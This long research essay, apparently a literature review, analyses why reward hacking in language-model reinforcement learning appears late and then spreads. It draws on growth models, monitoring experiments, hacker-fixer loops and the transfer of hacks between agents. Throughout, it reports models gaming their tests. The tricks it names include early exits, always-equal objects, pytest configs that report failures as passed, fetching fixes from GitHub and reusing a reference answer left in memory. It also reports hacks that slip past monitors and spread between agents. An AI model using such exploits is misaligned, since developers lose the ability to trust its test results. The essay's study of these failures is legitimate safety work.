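The wait for a first example of the hack varies a lot between runs, because a run that has gone 200 steps without one is no more likely to produce one at the next step than a run that has just started. About one run in ten would produce the hack in the first ten steps, and one in ten would still not have produced it after 225. If this wait determines when a hack emerges, the hack should emerge at very different steps in repeat runs.

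The onsets that Deng and colleagues measured vary less than the wait for a first example does. If they varied as much, using five runs to predict the median of five others would be off by well over 50% on average, but the average error was 24%. So the wait probably didn't determine most of those onsets, which makes sense because small models already use this exploit now and then before training.

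### From rare to common

After the first example, a hack still has to spread. A simplified policy with only two behaviours shows how long this could take. The policy hacks with probability p and does anything else with probability 1 − p. Its log-odds of hacking are ℓ = ln(p/(1 − p)), so ℓ is 0 when half of the rollouts hack. Let the reward gap Δ be the average reward for hacking minus the average reward for everything else. (In SimHack, Δ stood for a change in log-odds.) Let η be the speed of learning and t the number of training steps.

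The plain policy gradient, the simplest form of reinforcement learning, changes ℓ in proportion to the effect on average reward. If everything else earns R on average, the policy earns R + pΔ. A small increase in ℓ raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

dℓ/dt = ηΔp(1 − p).

When p is small, learning is slow because few rollouts contain the hack. To get the total time, we add up 1/(ηΔp(1 − p)) over every value of ℓ from the start to 0. Let r be the number of other rollouts per hack at the start, which is 99 if p is 1% and 999 if p is 0.1%. The sum is

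T = (2 ln r + r − 1/r) / (ηΔ).

With ηΔ = 0.1, this gives about 1,080 steps from 1% and 10,130 steps from 0.1%. The value 0.1 is arbitrary, so only the comparisons between the step counts here matter.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. If only the hack earns a reward and the groups are large, the standard deviation is Δ√(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it cancels the reward gap and leaves

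dℓ/dt = η√(p(1 − p)), so T = (2/η)(√r − 1/√r).

With Δ = 1 and η = 0.1, the hack takes about 197 steps from 1% and 632 from 0.1%.

Some algorithms, such as the natural policy gradient, divide out the whole factor p(1 − p). The log-odds then rise at a constant rate:

dℓ/dt = ηΔ, so T = ln r / (ηΔ).

This takes 46 steps starting from 1% and 69 starting from 0.1%. A constant rate is an idealisation for very rare hacks, because an algorithm can't learn directly from a hack it hasn't sampled.

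| Update rule | Steps from 1% to 50% | Steps from 0.1% to 50% | Steps from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 46 | 69 | 22 |
| Normalised reward, large groups | 197 | 632 | 53 |
| Plain policy gradient | About 1,080 | About 10,130 | 133 |

If the hack's frequency grows at a constant rate, making the hack ten times rarer at the start adds 23 steps to the time it takes to appear. The same change roughly triples that time with normalised reward and multiplies it by more than nine with the plain policy gradient.

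A steep rise in hacking doesn't require a sudden change inside the model. With the plain policy gradient, a hack that starts at a probability of 0.1% stays below 10% for about 10,000 steps, then goes from 10% to 50% in 133 steps. The update rule stays the same throughout, and the log-odds of the hack rise from the first step, though on a plot of the whole run it would look as if the model had suddenly discovered something.

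Real groups are often too small for the normalised formula to hold when a hack is rare. In a group of 16, a hack with p = 0.1% is usually absent, so the policy learns nothing about it from that group. When one rollout hacks, it gets an advantage of √15, or +3.87. On average, the rare hack then grows about 3.9 times as fast as with the plain policy gradient. The numerical total is roughly 330 steps from a starting rate of 1% and 2,700 from 0.1%.

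With 64 rollouts per task, a lone hack has an advantage of √63, or about 7.9, so a rare hack grows about twice as fast per step as it would with 16 rollouts. This agrees with Deng and colleagues' finding that hacking starts earlier with more rollouts per task.

### Comparing the rules with an experiment

Prime Intellect's experiments with secretly rewarded words allow a rough test of these rules, because the story-writing prompt had no other instructions. In the table below, each rule's learning speed is fitted to the 11 steps observed for "forgotten", then used to predict the number of steps for the rarer words.

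| Word | Outputs containing it before training | Observed steps to 50% | Constant rate | Normalised reward | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 51 | 147 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 63 | 220 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 | 29 | 87 | 421 |

Normalised reward comes closest overall, but it is too slow for "midnight" and "copper" and too fast for "tuesday". The comparison is rough because the lowest starting rates are uncertain and Prime Intellect doesn't state how it normalised the rewards.

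Slow growth in a word's frequency while it was still rare explains the long delay for the rarest words better than the early search phase to which Prime Intellect attributes it. Each step had 128 outputs, so "Tuesday" should have appeared about once every five steps from the beginning, and waiting for it to appear can't explain much of the delay.

In the runs that rewarded the word "silver", the word's rate rose from near zero to about half in roughly 20 steps. The variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of when the rate reached about half. Any yes-or-no reward given with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half, so this peak isn't separate evidence of a change inside the model.

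### What the two-behaviour model leaves out

In the two-behaviour model, a policy that starts with a higher rate of the hack always reaches onset sooner, all else being equal. The word experiments broadly fit this, but Deng and colleagues' comparison of different starting models does not. At least three factors that the two-behaviour model leaves out could explain the difference.

One factor is how hacking is distributed across tasks. Suppose one policy hacks in 1% of rollouts on every task. Another hacks in 20% of rollouts on one task in 25 and never on the others, an average of 0.8%. With normalised reward and the same speed of learning as before, the second policy reaches a 50% hacking rate on its vulnerable tasks in 30 steps, while the first takes 197. Whether the second policy reaches onset sooner depends on whether the hack carries over to the other tasks. A policy that always hacks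 on one task in 100 and never on the others also averages 1%, but that task gives GRPO no learning signal because every attempt gets the same score.

The reward gap between the hack and honest attempts also shrinks as honest attempts improve during training. If the hack always works and honest attempts succeed 10% of the time, the gap is 0.9. When honest attempts reach 80%, the gap is 0.2, and if the hack's growth rate is proportional to the gap, it grows less than a quarter as fast. This fits the result in *From Rebound to Remedy* that hacking took over sooner when fewer correct rollouts could contribute to training.

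A rule that penalises a hack can also help it spread. Prime Intellect told the model not to use any word containing the letter "v", which ruled out "silver", but the hack spread more readily than before. The company attributes this to the rule also excluding many ordinary words, which soon left the model little to gain from the writing task.

Chance matters most while a hack is rare, because one extra early example can bring the onset forward. The learning rate matters too. In the runs by Deng and colleagues, it rose for ten steps and then gradually declined, so a hack that was still rare near the end had less opportunity to spread. A longer run of this kind would also keep the learning rate high for longer.

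### Skills that arrive during training

A hack can also become more common because the policy gets better at carrying it out. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that hacking can appear abruptly as agents become more capable. They trained agents, none of them language models, to control traffic, manage an epidemic, give insulin and play the Atari game Riverraid. Of their nine flawed rewards, five led to a lower true reward, and four of those produced an abrupt shift in behaviour.

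In one traffic task, the agent controls a car joining a highway. The designers want short commutes but reward a high average speed. Smaller neural networks merge, which slows the other cars slightly. Larger ones stop the car on the ramp, which keeps the highway moving and raises the average speed but leaves the people in the stopped car stuck. Stopping a car is easy, so the larger networks' advantage may have been in finding the exploit rather than in executing it.

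These abrupt shifts occurred between networks of different sizes, not during a training run. Pan and colleagues also varied the length of training in Riverraid, where the true reward at first rose with the proxy and later fell, but they don't list that case among the four abrupt shifts. Their results are therefore evidence that hacks can appear in more capable models, but weaker evidence that hacks appear late in a run.

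They also found that the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of their environments, both in the first 1% of training and after hacking had developed. An engineer who checked the correlation early would have seen little reason to worry.

A hack can appear abruptly even when the skill behind it improves gradually. Suppose a hack takes five commands, and the policy gets each one right 20% of the time. The whole sequence then works in 0.032% of attempts. If the policy improves to 60% per command, the sequence works in 7.8% of attempts, 243 times as often. Recovering a fix from GitHub takes several commands, so ordinary practice with the command line could have made this hack appear abruptly in Qwen3-Coder-Next.

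### A test on language models

Beigi and colleagues looked for skills that their 14-billion-parameter coding model developed before it began hacking. At different points in training, they showed the model a task and a proposed program, and asked whether the program was correct, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and how it might exploit those tests. Two other language models rated the answers.

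The model improved first at judging correctness, then at predicting the tests, and then at reasoning about exploits, all before sustained hacking began. Scores on these skills also helped to predict hacking. Checkpoints that scored highly but rarely hacked went on to hack often as training continued.

This doesn't show that the model needed these skills to hack. At step 40, it was already using the object that compares as equal to anything, but it apparently believed this was a correct solution. By step 140, it wrote that the program didn't solve the problem but would still pass, so in this case the model used the hack before it understood that it was one. It may even have learned about the tests from the reward that its early hacks earned.

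In a further experiment, Beigi and colleagues identified patterns of activity inside the model that accompanied the three skills, then suppressed them. The model hacked less but kept most of its coding accuracy. This is some evidence that the skills contribute to hacking, even if a cruder form is possible without them.

More capable models can also learn a hack sooner when it requires no skill. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes training 8-billion-parameter models with a bonus for using the word "absolutely". The versions that reasoned before answering exploited the bonus sooner, although both they and the versions that didn't reason came close to the maximum within 100 steps. Since writing the word takes no skill, the reasoning must have affected the speed of learning in some way other than by making the hack possible.

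*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks. R1-Zero, which had more reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more. But reinforcement learning can teach both the habit of hacking and the skills it requires, and a comparison of finished models can't separate the two.

### Gradual decline without a new hack

True reward can also fall late in training without the policy discovering a particular hack. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated a large reward model's scores as the true reward and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then trained language models against the smaller reward models and scored them with the large one.

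The true reward rose and then declined along a smooth curve:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The true reward peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d ≈ 20, and the true reward is still only about 11% lower at d = 30.

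Without a penalty for moving away from the starting point, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so the decline would also look gradual on a training plot. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

The reward probably explains the difference from the early exit. A reward model gives a continuous score, and small errors in it can favour slightly longer or more confident answers, so the errors take effect a little at a time. A test script gives a program 1 or 0, and the exit line either works or doesn't, so the rate of such a hack can rise steeply, as in the model with two behaviours.

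Gao and colleagues also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. This seems to conflict with the abrupt effects of size in the traffic task, but they compared only two sizes. They warn that their formula may break down, perhaps abruptly, once models can actively manipulate the reward, as the coding agents discussed here already do.

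### What a model has read about hacking

A model's earlier training can affect how often it tries a hack. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, using two sets of invented documents that contained no examples of hacking. One set claimed that Claude always hacks when it can, and the other claimed that it never does.

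On tasks designed to elicit hacking, the largest model in one series hacked 4.7% of the time before reading the documents, 9.1% after reading the ones that described Claude as a hacker, and 3.5% after reading the others. The next-largest model didn't hack more after reading the documents that described Claude as a hacker.

The researchers also gave a smaller model, Claude Haiku, programming problems in which it could overwrite the test. After some simple training in how to format answers, the version trained on documents saying that Claude hacks tried to overwrite the test in 0.09% of cases and succeeded in 0.03%. The version not trained on those documents tried in 0.02% of cases and never succeeded.

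The effect of such a small change on timing depends heavily on the update rule. With the earlier illustrative numbers, an increase from 0.02% to 0.09% saves only 15 steps at a constant rate, but with normalised reward and large groups it cuts the time from about 1,410 steps to 670. These figures assume that every attempt succeeds, so they show only how much the rule matters.

Later, more realistic training reduced test overwriting to about zero, but the documents may still have had a lasting effect. In another experiment, models that had read about Claude hacking initially reasoned very little about reward. After reinforcement learning in an environment that accepted hacks, they reasoned about reward far more often than the other models. Hacking increased in all the models, but Hu and colleagues don't report when it became the dominant behavior. They describe the work as preliminary.

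The fine-tuning experiment by Khalifa and colleagues gives stronger evidence about timing because they tracked the hacking rate throughout reinforcement learning. In both cases, earlier training left a tendency that a short test before reinforcement learning could easily miss.

### How patches and harder tasks restart the clock

Patching one hack can lead training to reinforce another, as in the earlier example of the early exit and the skipped tests. The second hack may still take a while to spread. With the same illustrative numbers, a hack in 0.1% of rollouts would reach half of them 69 steps after the patch at a constant rate, or 632 steps after with normalised reward and no honest successes. By then, engineers might not connect the new hack with the patch.

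Beigi and colleagues found direct evidence that models switch hacks in this way. When they blocked some exploits, their model switched to those that still worked. In another experiment, they based the model's reward on the complete tests, which suppressed its hacking. The model could still explain the exploits when asked, and its hacking quickly returned when they restored the flawed tests. A hack that reappears after a long absence may therefore spread much faster than it did the first time.

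Harder tasks can have a similar effect, because honest attempts fail more often, which widens the gap between their reward and the reward for hacking. This can happen even if the model's skills and the flaw in the tests stay the same.

### Telling the causes apart

Saved copies of the model and its rollouts would let a developer test most of these explanations.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
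|---|---|
| The policy rarely samples the hack | Copies from before the rise hack at a very low rate, and repeat runs give widely different dates |
| The policy lacks a skill | Early copies can't carry out the hack even when the prompt explains it |
| Engineers patched easier hacks | The hack stays rare in a repeat run without the patch |
| Harder tasks arrived later | The date of the hack moves when the developer reorders the tasks |
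| The hack was present but undetected | A better detector finds it in old rollouts |

The test for rarity can require many rollouts. To be 95% confident that a hack occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 rollouts, a developer needs about 300,000 rollouts without a hack. Training at 1,024 rollouts per step takes about 293 steps to produce that many.

The Qwen Team could test for skill with less compute by telling an early copy of its model that the fix is on GitHub and seeing whether the copy retrieves it. If it fails, the hack probably appeared late because the model first needed better command-line skills. If it succeeds, the model could already carry out the hack but might not yet have been able to think of it without help. The team could check that by removing the hint and sampling the same copy many more times.

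## Does anything in language-model training act as an adapting opponent?

Patching is the only possible cause of a late hack considered so far in which somebody responds to what the policy does. In hide-and-seek, both teams changed at every training step, and one team's gain was the other's loss. A unit test, by contrast, checks the same inputs throughout training.

Several other parts of language-model training do change in response to the policy. Whether they resemble an opposing team depends on how fast they change, what they respond to, and whether they gain when the policy loses.

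### Engineers who patch

Engineers respond slowly to the hacks that they or their monitors detect. Baker and colleagues describe one intervention for each of the two systemic hacks in OpenAI's frontier run, while the policy changed at every training step.

The policy's reward and the engineers' goals also conflict only in part. Let a be the share of rollouts that solve the task honestly and h the share that hack it. The policy's average reward is a + h, while the engineers want a high and h low. If a rises from 30% to 80% and h stays the same, the reward goes up and the engineers get more of what they want. Hiders and seekers have no such shared interest, because a seeker can do well only by finding someone who is trying to hide.

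Researchers have begun to automate patching. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a loop of three language-model agents. A hacker tries to pass a task's checks without doing the task, a fixer changes the checks to block the exploit, and a solver confirms that an honest solution still passes. Frontier models could hack 323 (16%) of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks without seeing the checks' code. Many of these tasks had several distinct exploits, and blocking one led the hacker to find others.

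This is a real sequence of hacks and counter-measures, but the models were prompted, not trained between rounds. That makes it useful evidence about patching, because a hacker that finds a second exploit once the first stops working has done so without more training. In a training run, such an exploit could appear late simply because an easier one had been earning the reward until then. However, the hacker is instructed to hack, so its success doesn't show how often a policy in training would try.

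An automated fixer can also mistake correct programs for exploits and write tests that reject them. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), an attacker tries to write wrong bug fixes that pass the tests. When the attacker hadn't seen the reference fix, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" (31%) were that fix. Showing it the reference cut this share to 4%. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) adds a judge to keep honest solutions away from the fixer. That paper's loop can end early if the hacker uses up its allowed attempts without earning the reward, whereas a policy keeps producing rollouts for as long as training lasts.

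### A monitor in the reward

A monitor can respond to every rollout if its verdict affects the reward, but the GPT-4o monitor in OpenAI's experiment never changed, even as the model learned hacks that the monitor almost always missed. The model was adapting to a fixed target, as it does when it is trained against a unit test.

The monitor in the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) changes during training. The team trained a model called Qwen-Turbo on software repairs built from GitHub pull requests, much like the tasks for Qwen3-Coder-Next. The monitor checks each rollout's commands, network accesses and edits against a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original pull request, and a match lowers the reward. After each training interval, a reviewing agent reads a sample of recent rollouts, favouring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. New shortcuts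 that recur are added to the list before the next round of training.

Of the developers' methods discussed here, this comes closest to an opponent that adapts during a run, because the list grows in response to what the current policy does. But the reviewing agent gets no reward for catching hacks and doesn't learn from its successes. The main text also doesn't give the length of an interval or when each pattern joined the list. Readers would need that timing to check whether each addition led the policy to a new shortcut.

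The team compared the final model with one trained without the monitor. These are averages over three benchmarks of software repairs:

| Share of rollouts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in either way | 68.79% | 61.09% |

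The last row is the sum of the first two. It shows that the model trained without the monitor passes more often, so someone who looked only at test results would choose the model that hacks.

These figures come from the same monitor that shaped the reward, so they count shortcuts missing from the monitor's list as legitimate solutions. Training gave the policy an incentive to find such shortcuts. A detector not used in training would give a more reliable comparison.

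*The Verification Horizon* also plots both runs over training steps. In the run without the monitor, the tests kept accepting many programs, but the share that passed without a flagged shortcut fell sharply late in training. The text gives no step number for the fall, but the curve is measured and separates flagged from unflagged passes, unlike the curves for Qwen3-Coder-Next. The share could have fallen without the model getting worse at repairs, since a pass would also be flagged if the model looked up the answer to a bug it could have fixed.

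The late fall happened in the run where, as far as the paper describes, nothing adapted to the policy, and did not happen in the run with the changing monitor. This is some evidence that hacking can become common late without an adapting opponent. Repeat runs would strengthen this evidence, as would a third condition with a fixed monitor list. That condition would also show whether updating the list matters or whether any monitor is enough.

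### Do fixed rewards always stop working?

The Qwen Team concludes more broadly that no fixed reward can remain effective as the policy becomes more capable. A diagram in *The Verification Horizon* illustrates this with a reward that guides the policy, fails once the policy outpaces it, and works again after an upgrade until the next failure. The diagram contains no measurements.

The late fall in unflagged passes supports the claim for one set of tests and one model. The team also trained models to build web pages. When the judge saw only source code and screenshots, the models learned to write longer and longer code to raise their scores. With another judge, which scored recordings of a program clicking and typing on the page, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. Both kinds of reward were fixed, but only the first failed during the experiment.

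The paper's other two sources of reward provide less evidence about this, because neither was used in a long run of reinforcement learning in which a policy could find flaws in the signal. The team used feedback from users to fine-tune a model on records of past conversations, and used an agent that inspects whole codebases to select fine-tuning examples.

The theoretical arguments don't establish the conclusion either. The team cites Skalse and colleagues when it calls reward hacking inevitable under sustained optimisation, but their theorem doesn't show that training will ever reach a policy that hacks. In a footnote, the team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether that program behaves in a given way. This holds throughout training, so it can't explain why a reward would stop working partway through.

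In Qwen-Turbo's rollouts on its training tasks, 60% of all attempts passed the tests, compared with 72% of those that retrieved material containing the solution and 41% of those that tampered with the evaluation scripts. The team suggests that its earlier fixes had reduced the advantage of tampering. Another possible explanation is that the model tampered mainly on tasks it couldn't solve. GRPO compares rollouts on the same task, so averages across different tasks don't show which shortcuts training would reinforce.

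The paper proposes, as future work, that developers periodically update an evaluator to keep pace with the model it judges. It compares this to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images or other data and a second learns to tell that output from real examples. The two networks have opposed goals, so an evaluator updated this way would be a true adapting opponent.

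So far, the team has improved its codebase evaluator by rewriting its instructions. The first revised version picked the best of up to four codebases in 57.9% of cases, and the fourth did so in 67.4%. The fifth version, which had more detailed rules, fell to 59.6%. Revising an evaluator can therefore make it worse, which could give the policy new flaws to exploit.

### Training a coder against a test-writer

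*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained a coder and a test-writer together, starting both from the same small model. For each problem, the coder writes eight programs. The test-writer reads a program and writes tests meant to break it. A reference solution supplies the right answers, so the test-writer can't win by writing tests that expect wrong ones.

The system also remembers the tests that the coder has failed on each problem. Let H be the share of these old tests that a new program passes, N the share of new tests that it passes, and V the share of the new tests that are valid. Once a problem has old tests, the rewards in the main experiments are

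coder: (H + N) / 2

test-writer: V/2 + (H − N + 1) / 4.

Suppose H is 0.8, N is 0.6 and V is 0.9. The coder's reward is then 0.70 and the test-writer's is 0.75. If the test-writer finds harder tests that lower N to 0.4, the coder's reward drops to 0.60 and the test-writer's rises to 0.80. The two therefore compete on the new tests, but both rewards rise with H, and half of the test-writer's reward is for writing valid tests.

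Both models changed at every training step, so this opponent adapts as quickly as the policy. The run lasted 111 steps and went through the problems three times, so the models had little opportunity to adapt to each other repeatedly on any one problem, although skills learned on one could help on others.

Wang and colleagues observed each side responding to the other. In one example, the coder had to write a program that would list each set of three numbers with a given sum once. Its program passed the human-written tests but could list the same set more than once. After training, the test-writer produced inputs such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposed the mistake. The researchers also counted how many failed tests the system added and removed at each step. Removals rose sharply after step 38, when the coder began retrying tests it had failed earlier, and the two counts later converged.

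These exchanges involve bugs and harder tests, not reward hacks and counter-measures, since the coder's program was an honest attempt with a mistake in it. A test-writer of this kind could stop one sort of hack, because a program that only returns memorised answers fails when the inputs change. But it couldn't stop many systemic hacks, because it can change the tests but not the program that marks the answers. The published training script compares a program's result with the expected answer using Python's ordinary equality test, so an object that compares as equal to anything would pass whatever inputs the test-writer chose.

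The adapting tests also brought only a small benefit. The smallest model averaged 56.95% on three coding benchmarks after training on them, compared with 56.23% after training on fixed human-written tests. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 70.72% and 70.37% respectively. The gap would probably have been larger if the fixed tests had stopped providing useful rewards within 111 steps. A longer run could turn out differently.

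Other projects vary how far the two sides compete:

- *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one model for both roles and rewards its tests for telling correct programs from incorrect ones. The two roles aren't opposed, since a good test helps to identify good programs.
- *ACE* (2026) also has one model alternate between the roles. As the adversary, it proposes inputs without giving the expected outputs.
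- *ATGen* (2025) trains a test-writer on programs that pass its current tests but fail the reference tests. These programs have something in common with reward hacks, but the method searches for them deliberately.
- UTRL, as *RM -RF* (2026) describes it, trains two models, one to write tests that catch bugs and the other to pass them.

When the same model writes both the program and the tests, the two roles can collude instead of competing. Wang and colleagues warn that a model that can read its own program may write easy tests for it and collect the coder's reward. In their single-model comparison runs, they prevented this by hiding the program from the test-writer, so they didn't measure how quickly collusion would develop.

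### Hacks that spread between agents

One rollout in a GRPO group has no effect on whether another passes its tests, so the rollouts don't act as opponents, even though their advantages always add up to zero. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, a hider who locks a ramp changes what the seekers can do.

Agents that share work can affect one another, though usually as colleagues. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied whether a hack learned by one agent spreads to others. (This is a team at Meta, not the Anthropic team of Hu, Wright and colleagues.)

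The researchers first trained four open models to hack: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. Training took 500 steps on hard programming problems. The possible hacks were described in the prompt or in invented documents on which the models had already been trained.

The reward came from a lenient evaluator that runs the tests with pytest, a common testing tool, and loads any files the model supplies. It accepts an early exit, an object that compares as equal to everything, and a configuration file that makes pytest report failed tests as passed. A strict evaluator runs the program in a separate process and compares its output as text, which blocks all three hacks. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it used one of these hacks, passed the lenient evaluator and failed the strict one. They checked 400 such programs by hand and agreed with the label every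 time.

All four models learned to hack in both settings. Telling them not to hack delayed and reduced the behaviour but didn't prevent it. Among the models that had read the documents, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B adopted the early exit later and used it less than the models that favoured it. Measured curves show this, but the text gives no step numbers.

The researchers then used two of the trained models as sources and tested fourteen models that hadn't had this training. In the simplest test, a model saw up to ten programs that the source had written for other tasks and that had passed the lenient evaluator, then wrote its own. The table shows how often that program was a hack when the model had seen ten examples.

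| Model that saw the examples | Source: Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mostly configuration files | Source: Gemma-3-12B, mostly early exits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, without the training | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file spread more easily because it looks like ordinary testing code, whereas an early exit has no obvious connection to the task. A model with a low rate may have declined to copy the hack or been unable to.

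Failure made some models more likely to hack. In another test, models whose first program failed could see the error report and try again. After seeing ten examples from the Qwen source, GPT-5.5 hacked in about 25% of these cases. A hack could also spread through a written plan. When the Qwen source wrote the plan and could revise it, the coding models hacked on 2% to 41% of problems, compared with at most 1% with an ordinary planner.

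To see whether a hack would outlast its source, the researchers set up chains in which each agent saw only programs from the one before. Their analysis shows when a rare hack will spread. Let x be the share of hacks among the programs that one agent passes on. The next agent sees k of these, so it meets a hack with probability of about kx. If it then hacks with probability θ, and passes with probability u when it sees no hacks, the share of hacks among its own passing programs is about

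x′ = (kθ/u) x.

With k = 5 and θ = 10%, the share grows by a quarter at each step if u is 40%, and shrinks by more than a third if u is 80%. Hacks spread more easily on hard tasks because there are fewer honest programs to dilute them. On hard tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the early exit on at an increasing rate, and its programs had more persuasive comments justifying the exit.

The formula also shows why this isn't discovery through competition. If x starts at zero, it stays at zero, because an agent can copy a hack only after another agent has one. The seekers, in contrast, found box surfing without another team to copy it from. The agents in a chain also don't have opposed goals, since each is trying to pass the same kind of test. And the copying doesn't change the models' weights.

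Another test in the study adds something closer to an opponent, a separate model that reviews each program. Its rejections go back to the planner and coder, which can try again. Every reviewer reduced the number of hacks that got through, but even the most reliable ones rejected some legitimate programs. Here too, the agents respond within a conversation, and no model's weights change.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that many OpenAI agents shared information on an unauthorised message board while attacking the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. This happened during an evaluation, so it is not evidence about when hacks emerge in training.

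If a developer let agents read each other's work during training, hacks would probably become common sooner, because other agents could copy a hack that one agent found, and training could reinforce it in all of them. Copying could therefore explain why a hack spreads rapidly once an agent has found it, but not a long delay before then.

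## How far does the comparison with hide-and-seek hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison appears in OpenAI's own work. A 2025 paper on monitoring by Baker and colleagues lists areas where flawed objectives have led agents to misbehave. Its examples from control tasks include a boat race, a simulated bicycle, a robot arm that had to stack Lego bricks, and the hide-and-seek experiment, which Baker also led. The researchers cite these as evidence that reward hacking is common, and they make no claim there about when hacks emerge.

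At the end of their 2019 hide-and-seek paper, Baker and colleagues include box surfing among the "unwanted behaviors" that result when agents exploit small inaccuracies in an environment. But they also count it as the fifth of six emergent strategies, which they present as evidence that competition can produce complex skills.

Others have also classed it as gaming. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, gives "surfing" on boxes as an example of specification gaming, another name for reward hacking. The newsletter article *Ready or Not* describes the hide-and-seek agents as hacking the physics of the game world. More broadly, NIST, the US standards agency, writes that researchers have long known about loopholes in reinforcement learning, and that developers began to encounter them in language models as they used the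 method for complex tasks.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) traces a single progression from simple exploits in simulations to deliberate cheating and then coordinated cyberattacks. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* puts more weight on the difference between old and new hacks. It argues that earlier hacks were usually accidents of random exploration, either simple or slow to learn, whereas recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then cheat on purpose.

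Box surfing in hide-and-seek fits the essay's description of a slow accident, though the essay doesn't mention the game. Rogero agrees that early algorithms found their exploits "more or less by accident". The two accounts differ mainly in whether they stress the continuity or the change. The change matters more for timing, because an agent that explores at random has to wait for a lucky attempt, while a model that can work out how its grader operates may not have to.

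### Competence before the exploit

The seekers had already learned to drag objects, climb ramps and jump into forts, and box surfing combines these skills. A seeker that only knew how to chase would have been very unlikely to surf. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives a general reason why better agents find more exploits. If designers specify a task slightly wrongly, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that they didn't intend. A worse algorithm may miss it and end up closer to what they wanted.

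General tests of skill would have given little warning of box surfing. Baker and colleagues took a copy of the policy from each of the six stages and trained it further on five tests. In one, the agent had to lock a box and return to where it had started. Scores on this test rose from stage to stage, and the last copy did 20% better than the first. On the tests of handling objects, the copies did about equally well, including the one from the chasing stage, which had not yet learned to use tools.

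In language models, as in hide-and-seek, competence comes before most hacks, but the similarity is much weaker than it seems. A model gets most of its coding ability from earlier training, so it is already competent when reinforcement learning begins. Being good at the task can also delay a hack, as Wu and Tang found when they gave their models easier problems.

The closest parallel is a hack that takes several steps, such as retrieving a fix from GitHub. This may require practice with the command line, much as surfing required knowing how to use a ramp. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* predicts that difficult hacks will become more frequent once models are capable of them. But the essay compares successive models, so its prediction isn't directly about how late a hack appears within a training run.

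### A quiet period, then rapid spread

The long wait in hide-and-seek is well documented, with box surfing following ramp defence by about 270 million episodes. It's unclear whether surfing then spread rapidly, because nobody published the share of episodes in which a seeker surfed. It might have taken over within a few million episodes or grown slowly over a hundred million.

For OpenAI's frontier run, by contrast, Baker and colleagues describe a rapid spread of reward hacking but give no step count for the wait before it. Neither experiment therefore provides a measured case of a long wait followed by a sudden takeover, although the comparison tends to suggest one.

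The scale also differs. Box surfing emerged after about 380 million episodes, more than 7,000 times the number of rollouts in a typical small experiment. Episodes and rollouts aren't equivalent, because an episode of hide-and-seek is a short game between agents that started untrained, while a rollout may contain a long series of commands from a model that can already program. But a hack that needed anything like 380 million attempts would never appear in the small experiments.

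The experiments share a mechanism. The hide-and-seek agents learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO was derived. Under both, a rare behavior that earns reward can become more frequent, which gives it more chances to be reinforced. This applies equally to legitimate skills. Fort building, for example, took 25 million episodes, so a long wait followed by steady use doesn't distinguish an exploit from a legitimate skill.

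### Surprise

OpenAI wrote that its hide-and-seek agents used some strategies "we did not know our environment supported". Developers of language models have had similar experiences. After the Qwen Team removed the known routes to the hidden fix, its agents reconnected to GitHub.

An even closer match comes from the company Sakana AI, which built an agent to speed up code for graphics processors. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, the evaluation script ran a reference program, then the agent's program, and compared their outputs. The reference program left its answer in memory, and the agent's program reused that answer instead of calculating its own, so the outputs matched. Independent researchers discovered this after Sakana had released the system. As with box surfing, the agent exploited a detail that the designers had overlooked,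 without changing the scoring rule.

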